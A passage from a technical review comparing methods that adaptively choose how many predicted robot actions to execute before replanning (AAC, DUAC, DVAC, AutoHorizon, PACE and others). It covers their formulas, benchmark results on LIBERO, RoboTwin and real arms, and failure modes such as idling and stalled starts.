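Other groups have since compared their own methods with AAC. Nie and colleagues tested it on RoboTwin, a set of 50 simulated tasks for two arms, with 900 rollouts per task. Chen and colleagues tested it on LIBERO and on 18 tasks from RoboCasa365. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution*, tested it on SimplerEnv, which simulates tasks for a Google robot arm.

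| Tested by | Policy and tasks | Best constant tested (%) | AAC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | GR00T N1.5, LIBERO | 94.7 | 94.6 |
| Chen and colleagues | GR00T N1.5, RoboCasa365 | 66.4 | 71.1 |
| Nie and colleagues | π0.5, RoboTwin | 57.8 | 59.1 |
| Lee and colleagues | π0.5, LIBERO | 96.5 | 96.4 |
| Lee and colleagues | GR00T N1.7, SimplerEnv | 68.5 | 47.3 |

AAC's clearest success was on RoboCasa365, where it beat the best of five constants by almost five points. It made no difference on LIBERO, where nearly every attempt succeeds anyway.

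The failure on SimplerEnv is much larger than any of the gains. There the robot did best when it replanned after every action, and success fell to 45.3% when it executed eight actions at a time. With AAC, it made 10.1 predictions per successful attempt, compared with 8.6 when executing eight actions at a time and 46.8 when replanning after every action. AAC therefore chose mostly long horizons, although short ones worked best. The cancellation described above is one possible explanation, because the entropy rule does not shorten every chunk when the whole task calls for frequent correction. The minimum amount of movement may have added to the problem, because it can only lengthen the horizon.

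### When both plans are good

Suppose the policy has learned two good ways of doing a task. Half of the sampled plans move the gripper to one target and half to another 20 cm away, and the endpoints for each target scatter with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The overall mean is 10 cm from each target, so the variance along the line joining them is 10² + 1² = 101 cm², compared with 1 cm² around either target. Because AAC fits one Gaussian to all the samples, its entropy is higher by ½ ln 101, or about 2.3, than it would be for a single target, even though each plan is precise to about a centimetre.

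If the extra 2.3 is present at every step, it cancels out. It matters when the two plans begin together and separate partway through the chunk, because the entropy then rises where they separate and AAC tends to stop the robot there. Replanning at that point has little downside besides the extra computation, since the robot has not yet committed to either plan. But if both plans remain open and the robot keeps replanning, it may switch from one to the other.

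One remedy is to group similar samples before measuring their agreement. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Execution Commitment of Vision-Language-Action Models*, draw eight chunks, work out the path each would trace, and group similar paths. They select a group that is both large and compact, and measure agreement only within it. They acknowledge that their checks can't detect a wrong prediction that stays the same from sample to sample. AAC has the same weakness.

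### Measuring uncertainty around a single chunk

*Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (Ben-Ami, Netzer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called DUAC, which measures the uncertainty around the one chunk the robot is about to execute. DUAC uses the flow that turns noise into actions and needs no other samples.

During this process, *τ* rises from 0 to 1. Partway through, the chunk is a mixture *x* = *τA* + (1 − *τ*)*ε* of a finished plan *A* and noise *ε*. Many different pairs of plan and noise could produce the same *x*, and DUAC estimates how much those plans differ.

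Lv, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty in a Single Pass*, derive a formula for this remaining variation. They start from the fact that an ideal flow-matching network outputs the average direction from noise to plan. The average of the finished chunks compatible with *x* is therefore

*m*(*x*) = *x* + (1 − *τ*)*v*(*x*)

where *v* is the network's output. Now move *x* slightly in one direction. Finished chunks that lie further in that direction become more probable, so the average *m* moves too. It moves a long way if the compatible chunks vary widely and hardly at all if they are nearly identical. For Gaussian noise this relation is exact: the covariance of the finished chunks equals (1 − *τ*)²/*τ* times the rate at which *m* changes with *x*. Substituting the expression for *m* gives

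Cov(*A* | *x*) = ((1 − *τ*)²/*τ*) [*I* + (1 − *τ*)*J*]

Here *I* is the identity matrix, and *J* is the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each component of *v* responds to each component of *x*.

To choose a horizon, Ben-Ami and colleagues need one number per action. They take the block *J*<sub>ii</sub> of the table that belongs to action *i* and add up its diagonal entries, a sum known as the trace:

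*U*<sub>i</sub> = ((1 − *τ*)²/*τ*) [*D* + (1 − *τ*) tr *J*<sub>ii</sub>]

*D* is the number of components in an action. The sum of the traces over the whole chunk is the divergence of the flow, which is negative where neighbouring paths converge. With *τ* = 0.9 and seven components, a trace of zero gives an uncertainty of 0.078. A trace of −35 halves the uncertainty, and a trace of −70 reduces it to zero because all nearby paths end at the same action.

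A chunk of ten such actions has 70 components, so *J* has 4,900 entries. DUAC avoids calculating them all by estimating the trace with random probes. For each probe, it draws a vector *z* whose components are randomly +1 or −1, and calculates *z*ᵀ*Jz*. For example, if *J* had rows (−3, 1) and (2, −4), its trace would be −7. The result would be −4 when the two components of *z* have the same sign and −10 when they have opposite signs. These average to −7 because the off-diagonal entries cancel. Automatic differentiation can compute *Jz* directly, without building *J*. DUAC uses 40 probes per chunk.

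The formula is exact only for an ideal network. Lv and colleagues tested it on small photographs and brain scans and warn that a trained network can produce negative variances early in the flow. They replace these with zero. Ben-Ami and colleagues therefore treat the result as the model's own estimate of its uncertainty.

### Splitting the variance

The law of total covariance describes how DUAC's measure relates to the spread among AAC's samples:

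Cov(*A*) = E[Cov(*A* | *x*)] + Cov(E[*A* | *x*])

The left side is the spread of all the plans that the policy might produce from one observation, which AAC estimates from its samples. The first term on the right is the average spread that remains once the process has reached a particular *x*. The second is the variation in the average plan that different mixtures *x* lead to. In the example with two targets, if *x* reveals only which target the chunk is heading for, the law gives 101 = 1 + 100. DUAC estimates the 1 for the chunk that the robot will execute and leaves out the 100.

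The split depends on when DUAC measures it. At *τ* = 0, *x* is pure noise and carries no information about the plan, so the first term contains the entire 101 cm². Near *τ* = 1, the plan is almost settled and the first term approaches zero. Ben-Ami and colleagues use *τ* = 0.9 throughout. If 10 cm corresponds to one unit on the network's internal scale, and the scatter around each target is Gaussian, the first term at *τ* = 0.9 is about 0.55 cm². By then, *x* identifies the target and accounts for almost half of the variance around it.

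The value 0.9 was chosen because DUAC's scores agree best with AAC's entropy at that setting. The correlation between the two profiles along a chunk averages 0.80, so the two methods' uncertainty estimates usually rise in similar places.

DUAC also keeps AAC's rule for choosing the horizon, including the minimum amount of movement, so adding the same amount to every *U*<sub>i</sub> doesn't change the cut. The rule thus discards the overall level of uncertainty, but that level is informative. On LIBERO's Long tasks, Ben-Ami and colleagues found higher uncertainty in the later stages of failed rollouts than in successful ones.

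### What DUAC changes in practice

In one of the Long tasks, the robot must put two moka pots on a stove. It can start with either pot, so sampled plans may disagree even when each is good. AAC's entropy was considerably higher on this task than on the other Long tasks, while DUAC's measure rose only slightly. Over 100 rollouts, the average horizon was 7.5 actions with AAC and 8.8 with DUAC, so DUAC needed 15% fewer predictions. Both methods succeeded 75% of the time, so AAC's extra replanning wasted computation with no visible effect on success.

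The difference was larger on RoboCasa, where Ben-Ami and colleagues ran a version of π0.5 that predicts 50 actions.

| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | Success (%) | Average number of actions executed |
|---|---|---|
| Constant of 25 | 51.8 | 25.0 |
| Constant of 50 | 49.8 | 50.0 |
| AAC | 47.1 | 26.8 |
| DUAC | 52.3 | 29.6 |

AAC executed almost as many actions per chunk, on average, as the constant horizon of 25, yet its success rate was 4.7 points lower. That small difference in horizon can hardly explain the gap, which probably came from when AAC cut its chunks short. DUAC avoided the loss but beat the better constant by only half a point. Ben-Ami and colleagues tried only two constants on RoboCasa, and a shorter one might have done better than either.

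A single task, opening a double door, accounts for about a fifth of the gap between AAC and DUAC. On this task, AAC succeeded in 36% of rollouts and DUAC in 62%, and DUAC made about six fewer predictions per attempt. Ben-Ami and colleagues suggest that DUAC avoided replanning caused by the choice between valid strategies. The result fits that explanation, but the two methods also differ in how they calculate uncertainty within a single strategy, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

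DUAC is faster than AAC in the same group's tests. On an NVIDIA A100 graphics card, predicting one chunk took 68 milliseconds with a constant horizon, 583 with AAC and 204 with DUAC. Multiplying these times by the average number of predictions per attempt on LIBERO-PRO gives about 1.5 seconds of computation per attempt with a constant horizon of ten, 18 with AAC and 6 with DUAC.

Other implementations of AAC have much lower overheads. In Liang and colleagues' tests, GR00T took 83 milliseconds to generate one chunk and 106 to generate 20, because the graphics card generates the samples in parallel. Lee and colleagues tested AAC on a Jetson Orin, a small computer for use on robots. It increased π0.5's time per prediction by about a fifth, from 297 to 359 milliseconds, and doubled GR00T N1.7's. DUAC tripled the prediction time in Ben-Ami and colleagues' tests, so an efficient version of AAC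 could well be faster than DUAC.

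## Can the model's internal computation show where a plan becomes unreliable?

AAC samples 20 plans to measure uncertainty, and DUAC uses 40 random probes of a single plan. But a flow-matching policy already runs its network several times to produce one chunk, and each run produces intermediate results that the software normally discards. Several recent methods use these results to set the execution horizon, some with almost no extra computation.

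### Watching a plan settle

Feng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising Tells When to Replan*, propose Denoising-Variance Adaptive Chunking, or DVAC. DVAC starts from the same estimate of the finished chunk as DUAC, calculated from the unfinished chunk *x* and the network's direction *v* at time *τ*:

*m* = *x* + (1 − *τ*)*v*

Feng and colleagues call this the clean-action estimate. With ten denoising steps there are ten estimates, at *τ* = 0, 0.1 and so on up to 0.9. DVAC keeps the last five and calculates how much they vary for each future action *k*:

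*V*<sub>k</sub> = Σ<sub>d</sub> ⅕ Σ<sub>i</sub> (*m*<sub>i,k,d</sub> − *m̄*<sub>k,d</sub>)²

Here *i* runs over the five estimates, *d* runs over the components of the action, and *m̄* is the mean of the five. If the estimates for one component are 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0, that component adds 0.004 to the variance. If they are 2.0, 2.4, 1.6, 2.2 and 1.8, it adds 0.08. The robot executes the actions before the first one whose variance exceeds a threshold. It always executes at least one action, and executes the whole chunk if no variance exceeds the threshold.

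Subtracting one estimate from the next shows what this variance responds to:

*m*<sub>i+1</sub> − *m*<sub>i</sub> = (1 − *τ*<sub>i+1</sub>)(*v*<sub>i+1</sub> − *v*<sub>i</sub>)

The estimate reflects only changes in the network's direction, so a path that runs straight from noise to a chunk has zero variance even if the chunk sends the gripper to the wrong place. Feng and colleagues prove that, if the network responds smoothly, the error from taking a few large steps instead of following the flow exactly is at most a constant times √*V*<sub>k</sub>. This numerical error in computing the plan can be zero even when the plan is bad. The researchers describe the proof as an argument about local stability, not a safety guarantee.

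The case for using the variance therefore depends on experiments. Feng and colleagues recorded one rollout of π0.5 on each of the 40 LIBERO tasks and had another AI model, Seed-2.0-Pro, label every moment as moving or operating, where operating includes grasping, placing and pressing. The variance was higher during operation in all four task groups. DVAC also tended to choose shorter horizons during operation, but the correlation between phase and horizon was only about −0.27, so phase accounts for roughly 7% of the variation in horizon.

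### A threshold that rises with the uncertainty

The typical size of the variance differs greatly between tasks and even between rollouts, so a single fixed threshold would interrupt some rollouts constantly and others hardly ever. DVAC instead sets the threshold for each new chunk using the variances of all the actions in the last five chunks. The threshold is *μ* + *ασ*, where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of those variances and *α* is 2 by default.

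Suppose a policy predicts ten actions per chunk, and each of the last five chunks had the variances in the first row below, in some small unit.

| Future action | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent chunks | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 20 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| After the robot drifts | 12 | 12 | 12 | 18 | 18 | 24 | 120 | 36 | 24 | 24 |

The mean is 5 and the standard deviation 5.1, so the threshold is 15.3. In another chunk like these, the seventh action's variance exceeds the threshold, so the robot executes the first six actions. If the arm then drifts somewhere unfamiliar and every variance becomes six times as large, the fourth action's variance is 18. That exceeds the threshold, so the robot executes only three actions before it replans.

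The uncertain chunk then replaces the oldest one in the record. The mean rises to 10 and the standard deviation to 17.6, so the threshold becomes 45.3. If the next chunk is just as uncertain, only its seventh action crosses the threshold, and the robot goes back to executing six actions. After five uncertain chunks, the threshold reaches 91.7. The robot has replanned early only once, although its plans are still six times as variable as before.

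DVAC responds only briefly when uncertainty rises equally across a whole plan. If all ten variances jump to 25, the robot executes one action and replans. The threshold then rises to 27.5, so if the next chunk is equally uncertain, the robot executes all ten actions. At most a fifth of any set of numbers can lie two or more standard deviations above the mean, so once recent chunks resemble the current one, DVAC can no longer treat most of a plan as unreliable, however uncertain the policy is. AAC's rule does not respond to a uniform rise at all.

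### What DVAC gains

On LIBERO, Feng and colleagues used a π0.5 model that predicts ten actions at a time. The baseline, which executed five before predicting again, succeeded in 94.8% of 400 rollouts. DVAC succeeded in 98.0% and made 43% fewer predictions per rollout (18.6 instead of 32.6).

A constant horizon of seven actions, however, succeeded in 97.0% of rollouts with 23.2 predictions. DVAC had four more successes in 400 rollouts, a difference that could easily be chance. Success rates for constant horizons also varied unevenly, with 94.5% at six actions, 97.0% at seven and 95.5% at eight. With *α* = 1 instead of 2, DVAC's success rate fell to 95.8%.

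The rolling threshold was most useful on CALVIN, a benchmark in which a simulated arm carries out five written instructions in a row. The baseline completed 3.91 instructions on average and DVAC completed 4.04. With a constant threshold instead, DVAC averaged between 3.58 and 3.72 across three values spaced a factor of ten apart. The policy predicted only five actions at a time on CALVIN and the baseline executed all of them, so DVAC could improve on it only by replanning sooner. On 16 RoboTwin tasks, DVAC raised average success from 35.9% to 41.6%, but the baseline executed all 50 predicted actions, and Feng and colleagues did not test a baseline that executed a smaller fixed number.

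Other models gained less. On LIBERO, success rose from 95.0% to 95.8% for a policy built on the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL, with 30% fewer predictions, and from 93.3% to 93.8% for one built on Qwen3-VL, with 20% fewer. The older π0, which predicts 50 actions, reached 63.7% with DVAC's rolling threshold, below the 67.5% it reached with a constant horizon of 25. A constant threshold did better than either, at 71.5%, but made the robot replan 43 times per rollout, compared with 6.7 for the rolling threshold. Perhaps this policy needed frequent replanning throughout, which a threshold based on its own recent variance is unlikely to provide.

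The tests on a real two-armed robot are more encouraging. Each method had 30 attempts per task.

| Success (%), with predictions per attempt in brackets | 15 actions | 40 actions | DVAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cube in a bowl | 80.0 (25.7) | 53.3 (9.4) | 86.7 (12.5) |
| Stack three cubes | 70.0 (42.6) | 43.3 (17.2) | 76.7 (24.1) |
| Move test tubes from a rack to a plate | 43.3 (61.8) | 23.3 (26.5) | 53.3 (31.2) |

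DVAC succeeded seven more times in 90 attempts than a constant horizon of 15 actions, too few to establish that it is more reliable. But it made about half as many predictions, and it moved the test tubes in 64 seconds instead of 80. DVAC did much better than the horizon of 40. With the test tubes, it succeeded more than twice as often and made only five more predictions per attempt. Feng and colleagues didn't test a constant horizon of 25 or 30 actions, which would have been a harder test.

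### Reading the horizon from attention

AutoHorizon, a method by Wang and colleagues, uses the attention weights, a different by-product of the same computation. For each predicted action, the weights on the images, the instruction and the other actions add up to one.

In π0.5, Wang and colleagues found that all the actions in a chunk attended to the same parts of the images and instruction, with nearly identical weights. The fortieth action therefore relies on the same details of the scene as the first, even though the robot has moved by then. The actions also attended to one another, mainly to the first and last in the chunk. These weights were high for actions close to either end, dropped within a few steps, and then levelled off.

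Wang and colleagues interpret the first action as an anchor, because it follows directly from the current image and has accumulated the least error. They consider the plan valid for the current observation as long as later actions attend strongly to the anchors. Once this attention fades, they argue, the model relies increasingly on its own predictions, and errors can compound. They therefore treat the point where attention levels off as the limit of what the model can predict.

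To find this point, AutoHorizon averages the weights over the network's layers and calculates a pointer for each action *i*:

*μ*<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> *j* *S*<sub>ij</sub>

*S*<sub>ij</sub> is the weight that action *i* gives to action *j*, so the pointer is the weighted average of the positions that action *i* attends to, counted from zero. The software doesn't let the pointer move backwards, and it ignores the 10% of actions with the most diffuse attention. It then looks for the first action at which the pointer advances by less than 0.3.

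If the pointers are 1.0, 1.9, 2.7, 3.4 and 3.6, the advances are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. The pointer has stalled at 3.6, which AutoHorizon rounds down to 3 and increases by one, giving a forward horizon of four actions. It then repeats the calculation backwards from the end of the chunk to get a backward horizon. If the two horizons together cover the whole chunk, the robot executes every action. Otherwise, it executes only the forward horizon. If the backward horizon is six actions, the robot executes all of a ten-action chunk but only the first four actions of a 50-action chunk.

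On the real arm, Wang and colleagues again made ten attempts per task and scored the stages completed.

| Average score (%) | Best constant | Random horizon | AutoHorizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cucumber on a plate | 97.0 | 88.5 | 98.0 |
| Rubik's cube on a plate | 81.5 | 60.5 | 92.0 |
| Rubik's cube in a bowl | 97.5 | 77.0 | 99.0 |

AutoHorizon matched or slightly exceeded the best constant without requiring a search for it, which saves considerable robot time. Scores for the best constant with the cube and plate had a standard deviation of 35 points between attempts, so ten attempts are too few to show whether AutoHorizon's ten-point lead there is real.

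### Does attention measure confidence?

Wang and colleagues support the interpretation with success rates and don't compare attention with the error of the predicted actions. AutoHorizon clearly beat a horizon drawn at random for each chunk, but random horizons average about 25 actions on a 50-action policy, while the best constant horizons on LIBERO were between 5 and 15. A method could therefore beat random horizons just by choosing short ones.

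They also compared AutoHorizon with the two constant horizons on either side of its average, which is a much fairer test. AutoHorizon beat the better of the two by 0.8 points on LIBERO's Spatial tasks, 0.4 on Object, 0.5 on Goal and 0.2 on Long. These margins are within the noise, since constant horizons of 14 and 15 actions differed by 2.8 points on Long. Most of AutoHorizon's benefit in simulation seems to come from finding a good average length.

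A large attention weight doesn't show that a model depends on what it attends to. π0.5 gives an unusually large weight to the first token of the instruction, but when Wang and colleagues blocked attention to the entire instruction in the ten-action version, success changed by at most 1.4 points in any task group. In the 50-action version, blocking the instruction did lower success by about ten points or more in two of the four groups.

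Xu, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested a related signal directly by measuring how widely each action spreads its attention over the image and instruction tokens. They used entropy, −Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> ln *p*<sub>i</sub>, where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of attention that goes to token *i*. For π0.5, which has 968 such tokens, the maximum is ln 968, or about 6.9. Early actions in a chunk concentrated on a few tokens and later ones spread their attention over nearly the whole image, so entropy rose along the chunk, often to a plateau. It rose sooner just before a grasp than during the approach.

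That finding is hard to reconcile with the nearly identical weights that Wang and colleagues describe in the same model. The two groups used separately fine-tuned copies, and the spreading is most visible in the middle and later layers, but neither fact clearly explains the difference.

Xu and colleagues then compared π0.5's predictions with recorded demonstrations that it had not trained on. The correlation between an action's entropy and its squared error was 0.19. Because later actions are harder to predict, the team also controlled for position in the chunk, and the correlation was then 0.21. Entropy therefore carries some information about error beyond position. A linear fit on entropy explains less than 5% of the variation in error, but the relationship is far from linear. The quarter of actions with the highest entropy had an average error 10.4 times that of the rest.

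Their method therefore ignores moderate entropy values. It ends the chunk only where smoothed entropy stays above 95% of its maximum and has almost stopped changing. Otherwise, the robot executes the whole chunk. Because the cutoff is absolute, a lasting rise in entropy can keep shortening the horizon, which DVAC's rolling threshold prevents.

On ten RoboTwin tasks with π0.5, this method succeeded in 62.9% of rollouts, AutoHorizon in 57.6%, and a constant horizon of ten, the shortest tested, in 61.6%. The new method executed 18 actions on average before replanning, so it did about as well as the constant with far fewer predictions. On three real tasks with 20 attempts each, it averaged 61.7%, AutoHorizon 55% and the best constant 51.7%. In another outside simulation test, on all 50 RoboTwin tasks, Nie and colleagues found that AutoHorizon did slightly better than the best of three constants,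 with 59.0% against 57.8%.

### Predictions of different lengths

A policy can also learn to make several predictions of the same action in one pass. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Horizons in Action Chunking*, train one network to predict chunks of 3, 6, 9 and so on up to 30 actions from the same observation. The second action therefore has ten predictions, and the twentieth has four. A small added layer weights these predictions and averages them into the action the robot executes.

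To set the horizon, the software measures disagreement as how far the separate predictions lie from their average. The robot executes at least five actions and continues until the disagreement exceeds 1.1 times its average over those first five. It also stops when fewer than five of the lengths reach the next action. With lengths in steps of three, this limits it to 18 actions even if all the predictions agree. Because the threshold is calculated from the chunk's own disagreement, doubling every disagreement would leave the horizon unchanged, as in AAC.

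On LIBERO's Long tasks, π0.5 trained in this way succeeded in 98.4% of rollouts when it executed five actions at a time, compared with 95.4% for ordinary π0.5. With the adaptive rule, it could execute 2.5 times as many actions per prediction and still beat the ordinary model. Much of that lead comes from the training, but when Jing and colleagues compared the adaptive rule with constant horizons on the same trained model, the adaptive rule did better throughout. Unlike DVAC and AutoHorizon, the method requires further training before it can be used with a finished policy.

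### Sensitivity can be the opposite of uncertainty

Park, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Attention*, ask how much the right action would change if the scene changed slightly. Despite the title, their measure has nothing to do with attention weights. For a policy that gives action *a* the probability density *π*(*a*|*o*) after observation *o*, it is

Att(*o*) = E<sub>a</sub> ‖∇<sub>o</sub> ln *π*(*a*|*o*)‖²

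The sensitivity Att(*o*) is large if a small change in the observation *o* makes the planned actions much less probable. Park and colleagues assume that random disturbances accumulate while the robot acts without new images, and that their variance after time *t* grows as *t*<sup>2γ</sup>. The expected loss in log-probability is then proportional to Att(*o*) *t*<sup>2γ</sup>. For a fixed total number of predictions, the loss is smallest when the rate of replanning is proportional to Att(*o*)<sup>1/(2γ+1)</sup>. If the disturbances follow a random walk, *γ* is ½ and the exponent is also ½, so the robot should replan twice as often when the sensitivity is four times as high.

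A simple case shows how sensitivity differs from uncertainty. Suppose the policy samples one number from a Gaussian with mean *f*(*o*) and constant standard deviation *s*. The formula then gives a sensitivity of *f*′(*o*)²/*s*². Doubling the spread *s* divides the sensitivity by four, so the robot replans less often, whereas a rule based directly on uncertainty would make it replan more often. Sensitivity is highest when the policy is precise and its action depends strongly on the observation, as when a gripper closes on a small part.

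Park and colleagues train two additional networks to estimate this sensitivity, which the policy doesn't compute itself, and a third to forecast it over the coming chunk. If the policy uses cameras, they also train an image encoder. The robot executes actions until the forecast sensitivities, each raised to the exponent above, add up to a preset total.

They adjusted that total so that the average horizon was within half an action of the constant baseline's, so any gain in simulation must come from the timing of the predictions. With an average horizon of 32 actions, success on robomimic's Tool Hang rose by 10 to 19 points, depending on the type of policy and whether it used images. On Square, where the robot fits a nut over a peg, it rose by 5 to 7 points. A shorter constant horizon might have done even better, but it would have required more computation.

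A real robot arm had to pick up a cube while a motorised slider carried it sideways. With a constant horizon of eight actions, the arm succeeded in 42% of 50 attempts. When sensitivity set the horizon, it succeeded in 92%, with an average horizon of 8.3 actions. The constant version usually missed because the cube had moved by the time the gripper arrived, whereas the adaptive version shortened its horizon close to the cube.

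### PACE uses no uncertainty at all

PACE, from Nie and colleagues, needs only the planned motion. People tend to slow down before they grasp, release or align something, and a policy that imitates them plans the same slowdowns. PACE calculates the planned speed from the distance between successive joint positions, smooths it and looks for valleys. A valley counts if the speed first rises well above its starting value and then falls well below its peak. The robot executes the chunk up to the first such valley, or the whole chunk if there is none.

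If the planned speed starts at 0.2, rises to 1.0 and falls to 0.3, the rise is 0.8 and the fall is 0.7. PACE takes the smaller, 0.7, and compares it with a threshold from the training demonstrations. Fluctuations on an already slow stretch stay below the threshold.

On the 50 RoboTwin tasks, PACE succeeded in 64.2% of rollouts, compared with 59.1% for AAC, 59.0% for AutoHorizon and 57.8% for a constant horizon of 25 actions. The 95% confidence interval for its lead over AAC is 3.2 to 7.1 points. PACE's horizon averaged 24.3 actions, close to the constant 25, so its gain came from choosing where to replan. By default, PACE uses a separate threshold for each task, which gives it information that AAC and AutoHorizon don't have. With one threshold for all tasks, it still succeeded in 62.4% of rollouts.

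Nie and colleagues also tried every constant horizon from 1 to 50 on six of the tasks. PACE beat the best constant on five, mostly by small margins, and was 8.5 points worse on the sixth. On LIBERO the scores were close, with 95.3% for PACE, 94.9% for AutoHorizon and 94.5% for the best constant. On a real Franka arm that put vegetables on a plate, PACE succeeded in 88 of 100 attempts. A constant horizon of five succeeded in 87 but needed six times as many predictions.

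These results show that a method can gain from adaptive replanning without measuring uncertainty. They also suggest why uncertainty methods sometimes help. DVAC's variance rises around grasping and placing, so it may work partly as a rough indicator of the phase of the task. Planned speed could be a cleaner indicator. In 89 successful rollouts, 80% of PACE's valleys in planned speed fell within a tenth of a second of a transition marked by human annotators, compared with 42 to 46% for randomly placed points. The sensitivity results are consistent with this explanation, since sensitivity grows when the policy's actions are less spread out. All three methods plausibly benefit from getting a new image shortly before or during contact.

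Slow points might also be good places to replan because a slow arm can change course with less of a jolt than a fast one if a new chunk disagrees with the old one. PACE's success doesn't separate this benefit from the benefit of a timely image, and it doesn't show that uncertainty is useless. None of these experiments combined planned speed with uncertainty. Planned speed also doesn't indicate whether the policy is uncertain. PACE would replan at the same points in two plans with the same speeds, even if one was for a familiar cup and the other for a transparent cup absent from the policy's training.

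## What goes wrong when a robot replans too often?

Replanning early should help most when objects move, because an old plan soon sends the robot to the wrong place. Li and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology tested this with π0.5 in November 2026. Replanning more often sometimes helped, but with one version of the policy it left the robot barely moving.

In one simulated task, the robot had to pick up a lemon that started rolling at 5 to 25 cm per second. On a real Franka arm, the researchers tried three tasks with moving objects: placing a cylinder in a cup that someone pulled with a rope, grasping a rolling can, and picking a red cube out of three on a conveyor belt. The belt stood still or moved at 2.5 or 5 cm per second.

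For the conveyor task, they compared two checkpoints of a model, one saved after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning and the other after 5,000. Both predicted 20 actions, or one second of motion at 20 commands per second. In simulation, too, the best prediction horizon was about one second.

### The same slow start again and again

Two checkpoints trained on the same demonstrations, for the same robot and task, did best with different numbers of actions between replans. The checkpoint with less training did best when it executed five actions before replanning, succeeding in 71.1% of 45 attempts. The one with more training did best with 15 actions, at 66.7%. With ten actions, both succeeded in 48.9%.

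Li and colleagues trace the difference to the start of each chunk, where the checkpoint with more training barely moves the robot. If the robot replans during this slow start, the new image looks almost the same as the old one, so the policy predicts another slow start.

Suppose the first ten actions of a chunk move the gripper by 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 8 and 8 mm, and every new chunk begins the same way. A robot that executes all ten before replanning covers 37.5 mm, or 3.75 mm per action. A robot that executes five covers 3.5 mm, or 0.7 mm per action, so it moves less than a fifth as fast. A robot that replans after two actions never moves, unless a different sample happens to start faster.

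The timings on the conveyor fit this explanation. In successful attempts, the checkpoint with more training released the cube after 8.6 seconds when it executed 15 actions at a time, 11.0 seconds with 10 and 15.1 seconds with 5. Waiting for predictions can't explain the delay, because the computer prepared each chunk while the arm was moving.

Wang and colleagues saw their real arm hesitate or stall when it executed one to five actions at a time, and they also blame tiny movements at the start of each chunk. That would explain why the arm scored 0% at putting a Rubik's cube on a plate when executing five actions at a time. But it scored 91.5% at putting a cucumber on a plate with the same setting, so a slow start doesn't always leave the robot stuck.

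### When a stuck policy looks certain

Chen, Brakel and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation*, measured how often robots idle, meaning they hardly move for a period, during failed attempts. On nine simulated two-arm tasks, their main policy, which predicted 50 actions and executed 20, idled in 84.9% of its failed attempts. On a real robot hand inserting a connector, the share was 90%. A diffusion policy idled in 22.3% of its failures, though it could still get stuck retrying the same strategy.

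The researchers considered two explanations for idling. The policy might keep choosing the same ineffective action, or it might switch between actions so rapidly that the robot makes no progress. The variance of the sampled actions averaged 0.00038 in idle states, about six times lower than the 0.0023 average elsewhere, which supports the first explanation. A method that replans or slows down when samples are widely scattered would therefore not detect this idling.

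A likely cause of idling is that policies copy pauses from the demonstrations, since people often hesitate before a delicate movement. But the policy for the real hand learned from an automated expert whose data contained no pauses. It may have idled because the real world differed from the simulation in which the expert worked.

Chen and colleagues also tried to remove idling by deleting very small movements from the training data and executing 40 actions open-loop instead of 20. Only 3.5% of failures then included idling, but overall performance often got worse. They suspect that the deleted movements mattered for precision. Because they changed the data and the horizon together, it's unclear how much the longer horizon contributed to either effect.

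Nudging an idle robot back towards its starting position worked better. It raised average success by 4.4 percentage points in simulation and by 15 to 35 points on the real hand, with 20 attempts per setting. The small gain in simulation suggests that when a robot idles and fails, the failure often has another cause. In the insertion tasks, for example, objects often ended up in positions so unfamiliar that a nudge was unlikely to help.

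### A bottle cap that never turns

A robot that replans too often can also keep moving without making progress on its task. *REACT* (2026), which proposes a different way of running π0.5, analyzes such failures. It compares a policy that executes all 50 predicted actions before replanning with the same policy executing only the first ten. Across six combinations of task and real robot, with 30 attempts each, average success fell from 58.7% with 50 actions to 35.9% with ten.

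The success rate dropped most for unscrewing a bottle cap. With 50 actions, the policy succeeded in 36% of attempts on one type of arm and 57% on another. With ten actions, it never succeeded on either.

To open the bottle, the robot must grasp the cap, twist it and let go in one continuous sequence. When it executed ten actions at a time, it reached the cap but replanned before the cap had turned. The new image still showed a gripper beside a closed bottle, so the policy planned another grasp. If the robot had executed more actions before replanning, it would have completed the twist, and the next image would have shown some progress.

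Training a policy to predict only ten actions didn't solve the problem. Its average success rate was even lower, at 21.0%.

Replanning sooner did help on some tasks. Pouring rice up to a mark, the robot succeeded in 3% of attempts when it replanned every 50 actions and 33% when it replanned every ten. With 50 actions between plans, it often kept pouring after the rice had passed the mark. Success at hanging up a cable also rose, from 56% to 66%.

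### Switching between good plans

Suppose a policy can pass an obstacle on either side and chooses at random whenever it replans. If it replans ten times before reaching the obstacle, and each chunk moves the arm one centimetre left or right, the arm will end up only about 2.5 cm off centre on average, compared with 10 cm if it kept going the same way. It may then hit the obstacle. In practice, the choices soon stop being random, because an arm that has moved left is more likely to keep going left, so the danger is greatest while both routes still look equally good.

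*REACT* attributes part of the damage from short horizons to this kind of switching. In *What Actually Matters?*, Hammele, Huber and colleagues (2026) tested a version of π0.5 on 100 simulated household tasks from the BEHAVIOR-1K benchmark. Executing 13 actions per chunk instead of 26 lowered success by 11 percentage points and lengthened attempts by an average of 752 steps. They suggest that consecutive chunks may have followed different strategies. Repeated stalling could also explain the longer attempts, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

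Switching between plans may not be the main problem for most policies, because a policy can switch only if it still produces more than one plan. Zhang and colleagues found that diffusion policies often settle on one route even when two are equally good, and the stuck policies that Chen and colleagues studied produced very similar samples. When a policy does produce competing plans, the software can favour samples that agree with the previous plan, as Liu and colleagues' method does.

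### Waiting while the world moves

Li and colleagues measured the waits under synchronous execution on a task with no moving objects, in which the arm placed a cylinder on a cube.

| Actions executed before replanning | 20 | 35 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions per attempt | 7 | 4 | 3 |
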